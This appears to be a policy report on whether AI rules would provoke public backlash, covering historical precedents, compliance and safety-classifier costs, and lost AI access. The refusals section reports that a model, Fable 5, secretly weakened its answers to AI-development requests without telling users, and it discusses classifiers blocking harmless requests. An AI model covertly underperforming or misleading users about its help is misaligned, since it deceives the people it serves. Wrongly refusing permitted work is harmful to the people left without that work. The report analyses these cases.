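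The world oil market, not the tax, had caused most of the recent rise in French fuel prices, but drivers blamed the government. They had reason to think the burden unfair, because the government had just replaced the wealth tax with a narrower tax on property, and people in the countryside had no practical way to stop driving. The protests continued for months after the government dropped the tax increase, which suggests that the tax set off wider anger about living costs and inequality.

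### Britain's age checks

The interlock, the saccharin ban and the fuel tax all ended in retreat. The British age checks of 2025 produced many of the same early signs but have not ended in retreat so far. They are also much closer to a product rule for AI, since they made adults do something tedious before using an online service.

From 25 July 2025, the Online Safety Act required websites with pornography and some other harmful material to verify that visitors were adults. YouGov found that 26 per cent of Britons had encountered the checks within six days. Over the rest of the year, people completed more than 69 million age checks on just 32 services that Ofcom examined, 23 times as many as in the previous six months, according to the regulator's July 2026 statement *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children*.

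Opposition appeared almost immediately. Within days, virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, topped the British chart of Apple downloads, according to EFF, an American digital-rights group that opposes the law. A petition to repeal the act passed 400,000 signatures at about the same time and closed with 550,137, or roughly one British adult in a hundred, according to UK Parliament's *Repeal the Online Safety Act*. The petition is an imperfect measure of anger about age checks because its text never mentions them. Its organisers complained that small hobby forums, such as those about trains or hamsters, were closing because they couldn't cope with the act. On 28 July the government refused to consider repeal. MPs debated the petition on 15 December in a chamber where they could not vote on the question.

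The VPN figures show that many people avoided the checks, but it isn't clear how many kept doing so. In one set of Ofcom estimates, reported by The Independent (2025), daily users rose from about 650,000 to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 in November. A later set, quoted by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti in *В Великобритании удвоился спрос на VPN* (2026), describes a sustained rise from 1.2 million to 2.2 million. The two sets have different starting points, so they can't be combined into a single series. Other users left, and Pornhub's unique visitors fell by 31 per cent between July and August.

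Public support changed little by comparison. YouGov measured it at 80 per cent just before the checks began, 69 per cent just after and 75 per cent about eight months later. Part of the initial drop may come from a change in the question. Advanced Television's *Survey* (2025) notes that the earlier version asked only about pornography websites and the later one about any site that might contain pornography. Ipsos' *Online Safety Act* (2025), a poll of 2,196 people in the first days of August, also found 69 per cent in favour and only 16 per cent against. Support was lower among men (60 per cent) than among women (78 per cent). Reform UK, Nigel Farage's party, promised within days to repeal the act, but 56 per cent of its own voters supported the checks.

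Many supporters of age verification weren't convinced it would work. Only 31 per cent of the public, and 38 per cent of those in favour, told YouGov that it would be effective at keeping children away from pornography. People may back a rule without asking for proof that it works, because they approve of its aim or because opposing it would feel like siding with the pornographers. This is reassuring for supporters of AI rules, because the benefits of those rules would be just as hard to see.

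In June 2026 the government went further and announced a plan to keep under-16s off social media. Jackson (2026), in *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s*, reported Ofcom's standards for the checks on 29 October. VPNLab's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026) notes that adults will have to pass them too. The restrictions could start in 2027. They will be a harder test of public tolerance than the existing ones because they will affect services that people use all day and aren't embarrassed to defend, whereas few people wanted to campaign publicly for easier access to pornography.

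Some ways of enforcing a social media ban could erode public support for it. In Ipsos' *2 in 3 support social media ban for under-16s*, support fell to 50 per cent if everyone had to upload an identity document or credit card, and to 48 per cent if the government also outlawed VPNs. (Biometric Update's *Social media companies have failed to enforce their minimum age requirements* (2026) reports that ministers have dropped the idea of a VPN ban.) But support rose to 80 per cent if the law would also keep under-18s away from romantic and role-playing AI chatbots. The British public currently seems more likely to reward politicians than to punish them for that kind of AI product rule.

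### Costs that people accepted

Comparing famous revolts with rules that people tolerated is more informative than looking at the revolts alone. The revolts all involved an annoying cost, so someone who looked only at them might conclude that annoying costs cause revolts.

In 1969, eight years before the saccharin affair, the FDA banned another sweetener, cyclamate, because of similar evidence from animals. *The Regulation of Artificial Sweeteners* (Cummings 1984), a doctoral thesis funded by the tobacco company Philip Morris, cites surveys of public reaction to each decision. After the cyclamate ban, 87 per cent said they were grateful to the government for protecting them, and 18 per cent thought the danger exaggerated. In 1977, after the saccharin decision, only 16 per cent were grateful, and 69 per cent thought the danger exaggerated. Yet the cyclamate ban also affected consumers. Americans'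 consumption of low-calorie sweeteners per head fell by almost 30 per cent between 1968 and 1971, according to figures Cummings reproduces.

Cummings thinks the availability of a substitute explains much of the difference. People could still buy drinks with saccharin after cyclamate disappeared, but they had no substitute left when the FDA proposed to remove saccharin too. She also emphasizes the role of the diet industry, which had learned from its defeat in 1969. A trade group, the Calorie Control Council, spent close to $1 million in less than a month on a campaign that turned a question about cancer into one about personal freedom and urged readers to write to Congress. Americans also trusted their government much less in 1977 than they had before Watergate. All three explanations are plausible, but we can't separate their effects by comparing only two cases. Cummings concludes that the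 campaign might well have failed without existing public support.

Air bags, like the interlock, were meant to save people who didn't wear belts. They cost more than the interlock, at around $200 in the 1970s, but required no action from the driver. In a 1978 national survey, Americans preferred automatic protection by two to one over technology or fines that would force them to buckle up. NHTSA eventually required automatic protection, manufacturers moved to air bags after some unpopular experiments with motorised belts, and every new car now has them. Buyers pay for them once, as part of the price of the car.

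The removal of lead from petrol resembles the French fuel tax more closely. Most new American cars from 1975 had catalytic converters, which leaded fuel would ruin, so their owners had to pay a few cents more per gallon for unleaded petrol every time they filled up. Some cheated by using leaded fuel, and car makers persuaded Congress to postpone several emission deadlines. But drivers did not revolt, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. The premium was small compared with the swings in oil prices during those years, and the people who paid it also got cleaner air.

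### Five tests

These cases suggest five questions to ask about the cost of a rule: whether people feel it often, whether they feel it at once rather than years later, whether they can trace it to the rule, whether it is hard to avoid by switching to something else, and whether it seems unfair. The first three follow fairly directly from Arnold. The question about switching comes from the two sweetener bans, and the one about fairness comes from Patashnik's list of motives. The list omits Arnold's point about geography because saccharin users lived everywhere and still flooded Congress with mail.

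| Case | Felt often? | Felt at once? | Traceable? | Hard to avoid? | Seen as unfair? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Congress ended the requirement |
| Saccharin ban, 1977 | Yes | No, only expected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Congress blocked the ban |
| French fuel tax, 2018 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Government cancelled the increase |
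| UK age checks, 2025 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, by a minority | Most people still support them |
| Cyclamate ban, 1969 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Most people welcomed the ban |
| Air bags | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Standard in new cars |
| Unleaded petrol | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Lead disappeared from petrol |

If a "yes" counts as one point and a "partly" as half, the three rules that failed score between 4 and 4.5, and the four that survived score between 2 and 3.5. This is weak evidence that the tests work. Only half a point separates the French tax from unleaded petrol, and a different judge could easily close that gap. The comparison also covers just seven cases, and anyone scoring them already knows how they ended.

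Fairness alone perfectly separates the rules that failed from those that survived, but this result is suspect because the test is partly circular. Polls measured whether people objected to the British checks, but the main evidence that people thought the interlock and the French tax unfair is that they revolted. Asking the public about fairness before a rule began would be more useful. NHTSA had a warning of this kind when a third of drivers said beforehand that they would disconnect the interlock, but it ignored them.

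The tests have other flaws. Saccharin users reacted before they had felt any effect, so a credible threat to a familiar product can be enough. French drivers blamed the tax for a price rise that was mainly due to oil, so backlash depends on what people believe caused the problem, even if they are wrong. Drivers could avoid the interlock by tampering with the wiring, but this didn't save the requirement. A workaround probably calms people only if it is quick and easy. Downloading a VPN takes a couple of minutes, but disabling an interlock was more trouble, and Schlafly complained that the law barred her dealer from doing it for her.

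The table also omits the size of the cost, which must matter. Unleaded petrol and the French fuel tax look alike on frequency and switching, but unleaded added a few cents a gallon while the French tax added a few cents a litre, which is far more because an American gallon holds nearly four litres. The tests also leave out what Patashnik calls means and opportunities. A well-funded industry fought the saccharin ban, and Congress was ready to act. British opponents had a petition, but the government had a large majority and good reason to think that most voters agreed with it.

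By these tests, reporting and audit rules for frontier AI seem unlikely to provoke a mass backlash. An age check on a chatbot would affect users immediately and be easy to blame on the government, so the British experience is the best guide. An order to shut down a chatbot that people used every day could meet all five tests. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 and the withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026 are closer precedents for such an order.

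The reaction would then depend heavily on what else was available. If officials removed one chatbot and left several good rivals, most users could switch within minutes, and the episode might resemble the cyclamate ban. The FDA wrongly assumed that the public would accept a second ban as calmly as the first, even though the first had already removed the alternatives. A general pause, or a series of orders against every comparable model, could put AI regulators in the same position.

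## How much would compliance add to the price of AI products?

Most frontier AI rules would raise developers' costs without taking a chatbot off the market. Users would notice only if developers then charged more or offered less for the same price. The effect on users depends on how much compliance costs and whether that cost grows with the number of users.

### Fixed costs and running costs

Some compliance costs stay about the same however many people use a model. A developer needs staff to write its safety plan, lawyers to check it and perhaps an outside auditor once a year, and the same plan covers a million users or a hundred million. Other costs rise with every conversation, mainly those of monitoring and of safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that use computing power each time they check a request or answer for dangerous content.

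A company can't easily recover a fixed cost by raising its price. Suppose a developer with 50 million subscribers at $20 a month has worked out that charging $21 would lose it more through cancellations than it would gain. An annual audit bill of $50 million doesn't change this calculation, because the company owes the same amount whether customers stay or leave. An extra dollar a month of computing per subscriber does change it, because each cancellation now saves the company a dollar. Running costs should therefore push prices up fairly quickly, while fixed costs mostly reduce profits at first. (This assumes that developers already charge the most profitable price. Some may be charging less to attract users, and a new fixed cost might persuade them to stop sooner.)

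Fixed costs do more to discourage new companies. A newcomer has to decide whether to enter before it has subscribers to spread these costs across, and it can't charge $30 for a similar product when established rivals charge $20. If weaker competition then raised prices, the increase would take years, and customers wouldn't be notified of it.

American laws already limit this problem. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that SB 53's most significant obligations apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year together with their affiliates, so a small laboratory owned by a very large company is still covered. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold. It also excludes companies that only build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance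 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Those companies could still pay indirectly. If a tutoring app spent 30 per cent of its revenue on access to a model, and the model's developer raised its price by 5 per cent, the app would need to charge 1.5 per cent more to cover it.

### Estimates for reports and audits

The available estimates of these fixed costs are weak. The closest official American figure comes from a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to report every quarter. The bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. If all 15 had to report, each would spend about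 333 hours a year, which would cost about $33,500 at the $100.61 hourly rate that a Californian study used for lawyers.

The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency-payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per firm. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours.

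Rinehart (2025) used a similar method for the RAISE Act. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* estimates that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Language models guessed these figures from a June 2025 version of the bill, which still required regular outside audits. New York has since brought the act closer to California's SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, so a developer can probably reuse much of the same paperwork. SB 53 also lacks the annual independent audits that its predecessor, SB 1047, would have required, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its reporting hours should therefore be nearer the bottom of Rinehart's range than the top.

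The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't estimate the cost of compliance. It says only that assessing the most serious risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* cites a German government estimate of roughly $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year, but that estimate was for a "high-risk" system, a separate legal category that covers uses such as screening job applicants. A frontier developer might well pay more. For example, the code gives it only two days to report some disruptions of critical infrastructure, so it would need staff on call.

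Official estimates of paperwork also have a poor record. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 of them, and Rinehart reports that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. But the estimates for AI rules could be badly wrong and still have little effect on what customers pay. A company that needed 2,810 hours of work at $395 an hour, the highest contractor rate Rinehart cites, would spend $1.1 million. A developer with $40 billion in revenue could recover this by charging each $20-a-month subscriber less than one extra cent a year. If the estimate were too low by a factor of 100, the extra charge would be about 66 cents a year.

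Counting only hours of paperwork leaves out auditors' fees and the computing power needed for tests, which could cost much more. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research, and technical staff to work alongside its evaluators. These offers were voluntary, but a law such as the SAFE AI Act could require something similar from every frontier developer.

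### Classifiers have become much cheaper

Anthropic has published several figures for the cost of its classifiers, and the early ones were high. Its first system increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers estimated this kind of overhead by taking 1,000 exchanges from the company's chatbot, counting the tokens (fragments of words) that the classifiers would process and generate, and pricing them at the rates Anthropic charges customers. The result was therefore an estimate at list prices, not a measurement of what the company spent on computing.

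Anthropic then tried a stronger classifier that read each answer together with the question. This cut successful attempts to get round the safeguards by more than half in tests, but it increased computing costs by 50 per cent. To reduce the expense, the company ran this classifier only on exchanges that a probe had flagged as suspicious. The probe is a tiny classifier that checks every exchange by reusing calculations the main model has already made. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1 per cent to computing costs. The system also refuses fewer harmless requests.

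*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, to show why the probe needs so little compute. According to the paper, the model has 46 layers with 4,096 values in each, so a probe that reads all of them needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. The model needs roughly 54 billion, at two operations for each of its 27 billion parameters. The probe therefore adds less than 0.001 per cent to the model's compute, and nearly all of the remaining overhead presumably comes from the second stage.

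The 1 per cent figure comes from the company that built the system, and it describes traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, an older model. The classifiers were designed mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5 also has cybersecurity classifiers, so its total is probably higher.

Anthropic adopted these classifiers though no law required them. A rule requiring them would cost Anthropic nothing extra, but it would be a new expense for a competitor that had skipped them. Estimates of a safety rule's cost can easily be too high if they include everything a developer spends on safety, since the developer would have spent much of that money anyway.

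### What happens to a $20 subscription

A formula combines the two kinds of cost. Inference is the computing done to answer users, and pass-through is the share of the added cost that customers pay.

*Proportional price rise = pass-through × (yearly compliance cost ÷ revenue + inference share of price × proportional rise in inference cost)*

The examples below are illustrations, not forecasts. They all start from a $20 monthly subscription and assume that companies pass all added costs on to subscribers. Examples in which inference costs rise also assume that inference makes up half the price, unless the table gives another share.

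| Illustration | Assumptions | Added to $20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and audits, large developer | $50 million a year, $40 billion revenue | 2.5 cents |
| Very large testing programme | $1 billion a year, $40 billion revenue | 50 cents |
| Current classifiers | Inference cost up 1% | 10 cents |
| Heavier monitoring | Inference cost up 10% | $1.00 |
| Heavier monitoring, costlier answers | Inference cost up 10%, inference 80% of price | $1.60 |
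| First-generation classifiers | Inference cost up 23.7% | $2.37 |
| Reports and audits, smaller developer | $50 million a year, $600 million revenue | $1.67 |
| Reports and audits, newcomer | $50 million a year, $100 million revenue | $10.00 |

For a large developer, $50 million would be a generous budget for reports and audits. It could pay for 100 compliance staff at $300,000 each and leave $20 million for auditors. (The same sum came to eight cents a month per subscriber in an earlier example because that company earned only $12 billion a year from subscriptions.) Even $1 billion would add less to prices than a 10 per cent rise in the cost of inference, so legislators who worry about prices should focus most on requirements that apply to every conversation.

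A rule would have to increase inference costs by 65 per cent to add $6.50 a month to the subscription, about as much as the French fuel-tax rise cost in the earlier example. None of Anthropic's classifiers increased inference costs by that much.

Assuming full pass-through may overstate or understate the price increase. A developer with strong competitors might pass on only half of its costs, which would halve every figure in the table. But a company that always charged twice what it spent on inference would respond to a 10 per cent rise in that spending by adding $2 to its price, not $1.

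A $50 million bill is unrealistic for most small developers, despite the alarming results it produces for them. A company with $600 million in revenue that spent $1.1 million on paperwork, the high estimate for the RAISE Act, would need less than four cents a month from each subscriber to cover it. A newcomer with $100 million in revenue would fall below the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties in California and New York. It would face serious difficulty only if a law required expensive audits or tests and had no revenue threshold. Even then, its customers would probably switch to a cheaper rival rather than pay the $10 increase.

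Developers are likely to keep a round price such as $20 a month rather than charge $20.03, and they can cover the extra cost by reducing how much people may use the product. If each answer cost 10 per cent more to produce, cutting everyone's use by about 9 per cent would keep spending on inference the same. A lower limit would mainly affect the heaviest users. When Anthropic announced weekly limits in July 2025, it expected them to affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers, according to Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* (2025). One customer had reportedly used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a single $200 subscription.

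### Developers change their own prices by more

These amounts are small next to the price changes developers make for commercial reasons. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of its earlier Mythos Preview (MacRumors, *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*, 2026). It kept those prices for Fable 5.1 in September but charged 75 per cent less for rereading material the model had already processed (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The next version, Fable 5.2, costs 20 per cent less, at $8 and $40.

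If heavier monitoring had added 5 per cent to the price of Fable 5.2, as in the $1 example, customers would have seen a price cut of 16 per cent instead of 20. They would still have been pleased, and they could not have known that the cut would otherwise have been four points larger. Compliance costs are therefore very hard to trace while prices are falling, and would be easier to notice if prices were flat or rising.

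Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also lists a charge similar to the cost a product rule might add. Business customers and programmers pay 1.1 times the normal rate if they need their requests processed inside the United States. A law requiring domestic processing could therefore raise prices for business customers and programmers by about 10 per cent, far more than a reporting rule could plausibly add.

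### The dispute over Fable 5

Fable 5's pricing also led to a public dispute in July 2026. When Anthropic released the model on 9 June, its paid plans included it only until 22 June. From 23 June, subscribers would have to buy usage credits, paying for every token on top of their subscription. The company said it would return the model to the plans when it had enough computing capacity.

A government export-control order interrupted this plan on 12 June, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. When it brought Fable 5 back on 1 July, it let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly usage limits on the model through 7 July, after which they would need credits. The main complaint was the one in TweakTown's headline, *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*.

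Anthropic changed its mind a few hours before the deadline and extended access to 12 July. Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026) attributed the decision to user complaints. Around midnight on 12 July, the company announced another extension, to 19 July. By then many people were as annoyed by the short notice as by the price. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic extends Claude Fable 5 access to July 19 amid user backlash* (2026) describes a widely shared post in which someone welcomed the extra week but asked why Anthropic didn't make Fable 5 a permanent part of its plans.

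Competition had also increased. OpenAI had made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available on 9 July, and it came close to Fable 5 on several benchmarks at a much lower cost per task. OpenAI also temporarily removed one of its usage limits. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought uncertainty about Fable 5 was driving users to OpenAI and urged Anthropic to keep the model in its plans permanently.

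On 18 July Anthropic partly gave way, announcing that from 20 July Fable 5 would stay in the Max plans, which cost $100 and $200 a month, and in premium Team seats, again for up to half of the weekly limits. Subscribers to the $20 Pro plan would have to use credits and would receive a one-time $100 credit. A temporary 50 per cent increase in usage limits ended at the same time, so the limits fell by a third, as The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reported. Anthropic admitted that users had found the process frustrating. Pro subscribers must still pay for all Fable models with credits, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*.

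For a Pro subscriber, moving to the cheapest individual plan that includes Fable 5 costs another $80 a month. That is 80 times the increase from heavier monitoring in the table and 3,200 times the increase from reports and audits. (The comparison is a little unfair, because Pro subscribers can keep their old price if they use Anthropic's other models.)

Anthropic's stated reason was a shortage of computing capacity, which the formula leaves out. A development limit that capped the computing power companies could use to run models might create the same kind of shortage and raise prices far more than any audit. A pause in training could do the opposite at first by freeing chips to serve customers. After the July decision, Willison (2026) wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back its own training to free chips. Over several years, though, a pause might prevent new models that would have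 been cheaper to use.

### Whom did users blame?

In these press accounts, subscribers blamed Anthropic for the July terms. The government's order had used up most of the original two weeks of included access, but Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) described the shorter period as a cut by Anthropic and said the new restriction came from the company this time, not the government.

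The subscribers were largely right, because Anthropic had planned to charge for Fable 5 before the government intervened. The dispute is therefore only weak evidence about what would happen if a rule did raise a price. Journalists also relied on social-media posts, and people who post about usage limits are probably much heavier users than average. Nobody seems to have surveyed ordinary subscribers, many of whom may not have noticed.

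The dispute does suggest why a modest price rise probably wouldn't turn people against a regulator. Customers would struggle to tell whether the price had gone up because of a rule or because of computing shortages, competition, or more expensive electricity and memory chips. They also have faster remedies than political action. Anthropic's customers won an extension within a week of the new terms, and those who were still unhappy could try GPT-5.6 Sol.

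A developer that wanted its customers to blame the government could make the cost more visible. American phone companies often list regulatory charges separately on their bills, and an AI company could similarly add a $1 "AI safety fee", even if its true cost was 2.5 cents. Opponents of the rule could then show voters the fee. But a rival under the same rule could absorb the few cents and advertise that it charged no fee.

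## Would users notice blocked requests, missing features or late releases?

Rules can make a product worse without changing its price. A model might refuse requests it could safely answer, lose a feature, or come out later. A company can absorb a few cents of extra cost without telling anyone, but the person who asked a question will see that the model refused to answer it.

### Why models refuse harmless requests

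Classifiers can't perfectly separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. A programmer looking for a flaw in her own code may type the same words as a criminal looking for that flaw in someone else's. The developer has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it, and a stricter setting blocks more ordinary work as well as more attacks.

Dangerous requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose 100 out of a million coding requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would block about 10,100 requests, roughly 10,000 of them harmless.

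Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a "safety margin", and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin catches dangerous requests that look almost innocent. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, because someone who finds a narrow trick may only unblock harmless requests within the margin.

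When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, answers instead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, simply refuses advanced cybersecurity requests in its public version, although OpenAI plans looser safeguards for some users through a programme called Daybreak.

Government pressure has already led to more wrongly blocked requests. After the government ordered the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique that had alarmed officials. It succeeds in over 99 per cent of cases, but Anthropic admitted that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A programmer whose debugging session dropped to Opus 4.8 in July was indirectly affected by the government's decision. But the notice she saw came from Anthropic, and she would have had to read the company's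 blog to learn about the government's role.

### Who runs into the refusals

The angriest complaints about Fable 5's safeguards came from specialists. They began within hours of the model's release on 9 June, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Readers of the 319-page system card, which describes the model's safety testing, had found a paragraph about requests for help with cutting-edge AI development. Fable 5 would deliberately weaken its answers to these requests without telling the user.

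Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best tools in this way. Dean Ball thought such "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Some AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected. By the next day the company had apologised and promised to make the limits visible, but it kept them in place.

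Anthropic estimated that these limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. If they were spread evenly, someone who sent 20 requests a day would run into one about every five and a half months. They weren't spread evenly, so an AI researcher might run into one every day, while someone planning a holiday never would.

The cybersecurity classifiers reach more people because many users write code. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 1,908 American users of AI chatbots in March 2026 for *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). About 40 per cent used them for technical help such as coding or formatting data, 55 per cent for practical guidance and 84 per cent to look for information. Only some of the technical users will ever write anything that resembles an attack. Fable 5 also restricts some biology requests, which presumably affects students and laboratory scientists most.

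A law that required refusals on these few dangerous subjects would therefore annoy programmers, security researchers and scientists, but few other people. But more than half of users ask for practical guidance, so they would notice a ban on medical or legal advice within days.

### Italy loses ChatGPT for four weeks

On 31 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. The national data protection authority, the Garante, had found no legal basis for using people's personal data to train the model, and OpenAI wasn't checking that users were at least 13. The Garante was enforcing privacy law, and nobody had yet enacted a frontier AI rule, but the effect on users was the same as that of an order to withdraw a product.

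The complaints were about usefulness. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, criticised the block within two days, according to Reuters' *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive* (2023). In remarks quoted in Futurism's *AI Italiano*, he called ChatGPT a work tool for young people and companies and warned that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe. There was also a petition to bring the chatbot back, but the signatories listed by the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano were academics, investors and entrepreneurs rather than typical users.

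The dispute ended before it could grow. The Garante gave OpenAI until 30 April to explain its use of personal data, establish a legal basis for training on it, and give users and non-users rights over it. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, as Chan (2023) reported for the Associated Press.

Economists have used those four weeks to measure what people lost, with inconsistent results. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half in the first two working days. They replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), so the figure is no longer a good one to cite. For the new paper, they followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and three nearby countries. They found no systematic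 effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though this group did slightly less of their routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code and they couldn't spot the faults.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) compared 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal over a longer period of four months, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4 per cent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. Both results can be right, because Kreitmeir and Raschky compared only four working days on either side of the ban, and software projects take longer than that. A programmer might easily blame a 6.4 per cent loss on a bad month.

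Two studies of financial markets also found an effect. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed less exposed firms by about 9 per cent during the ban. That gap seems too large for the temporary loss of a four-month-old chatbot, unless investors feared that the ban would last or that more bans would follow. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, a later article by the same economists, found that Italian analysts used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

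People would probably react more strongly today than Italians did when ChatGPT was blocked. ChatGPT was new then, few people had built their work around it, and those who had could often get round the block. GitHub Copilot, a popular coding assistant, still worked. Websites explained how to use a VPN, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that more Italians used one.

### GPT-4o and the people who wanted it back

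The best-documented protest over a lost AI product was about a company's decision, not a government's. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back as an option. It permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

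Many users wrote about the model as if it were a person. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how several GPT models handle psychological safety, argues that previous research supports reading the protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a considered judgement that the new model was less capable.

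Three other studies counted what people posted. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, sorted 150 posts from the first two days, half of them in Japanese. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts over eight months and used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify them.

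| Study | Posts counted | Attachment | Practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naito | 150 | 78% of Japanese posts, 38% of English posts | 9% mentioned habits or performance |
| Lai | 1,482 | 27% | 13% |
| Wu | 22,879 that gave a reason | 37% cited trust or a relationship | 11% cited personal support or past collaboration |

Attachment leads in all three, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. Another 31 per cent of the posts in Wu's count praised GPT-4o's style or the quality of its answers, and those users may have valued it as company or for tasks such as writing advertising copy. People who only wanted a tool may have switched to another one without posting anything. Searching for #keep4o also favours the people who most wanted to keep the model.

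Users also resented having no say. Lai argues that the forced switch turned private disappointment into a campaign about rights. Among the posts Wu counted that gave a reason, 29 per cent cited users' rights or fair treatment. Lai's evidence is correlational, but it suggests that advance notice and a period with both models available would have calmed some of the anger. OpenAI gave notice the second time, but according to Wu the protest was even louder. OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

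The posts Wu studied came from only 6,270 accounts, which wrote nearly ten each. Even if every account had belonged to an American adult, they would have made up about one in 18,000 of the country's chatbot users. The true share was much lower, because the posts were in 38 languages. Many more people may have been upset without posting, but a protest of this size would not by itself frighten legislators.

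Naito argues that attachment shortens the period in which regulators can easily change a model. Once people treat a chatbot as a friend, even a safety fix can feel like having that friend taken away. This is probably partly right, but OpenAI retired GPT-4o six months later, so attachment seems only to have delayed the change.

### When a government removes a companion

Something closer to a government version of the GPT-4o case has now happened in China, where regulation led companies to remove a feature. China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported as the date approached that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents. A quiet reaction wouldn't show that users didn't mind, since people in China risk a good deal by protesting and censors may delete what they write. That makes it difficult to learn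 much from this case about how users in democracies would react.

An American or British rule against companion chatbots would make some people very angry. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users described the change as their companion's death, according to a study that Lai cites. But the rule would probably please many more people than it hurt if it protected children, judging by the British Ipsos poll on social media.

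### What access is worth to users

Economists use consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price, to measure what people would lose without it. Someone who values a free chatbot at $30 a month gets a surplus of $30 a month. In a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson put the total for American users of generative AI at $97 billion in 2024, against about $7 billion in revenue for the main companies. Slides by Collis show that the total comes from multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month and by 12 months.

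Brynjolfsson and Collis have since updated this with three other economists. They asked each survey respondent whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a random sum between $1 and $500, then estimated how the share of people who accept rises with the offer. The average user would need $124.50. With about 115 million adult users, that comes to $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the most recent figure, from July 2026, as $183 billion, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

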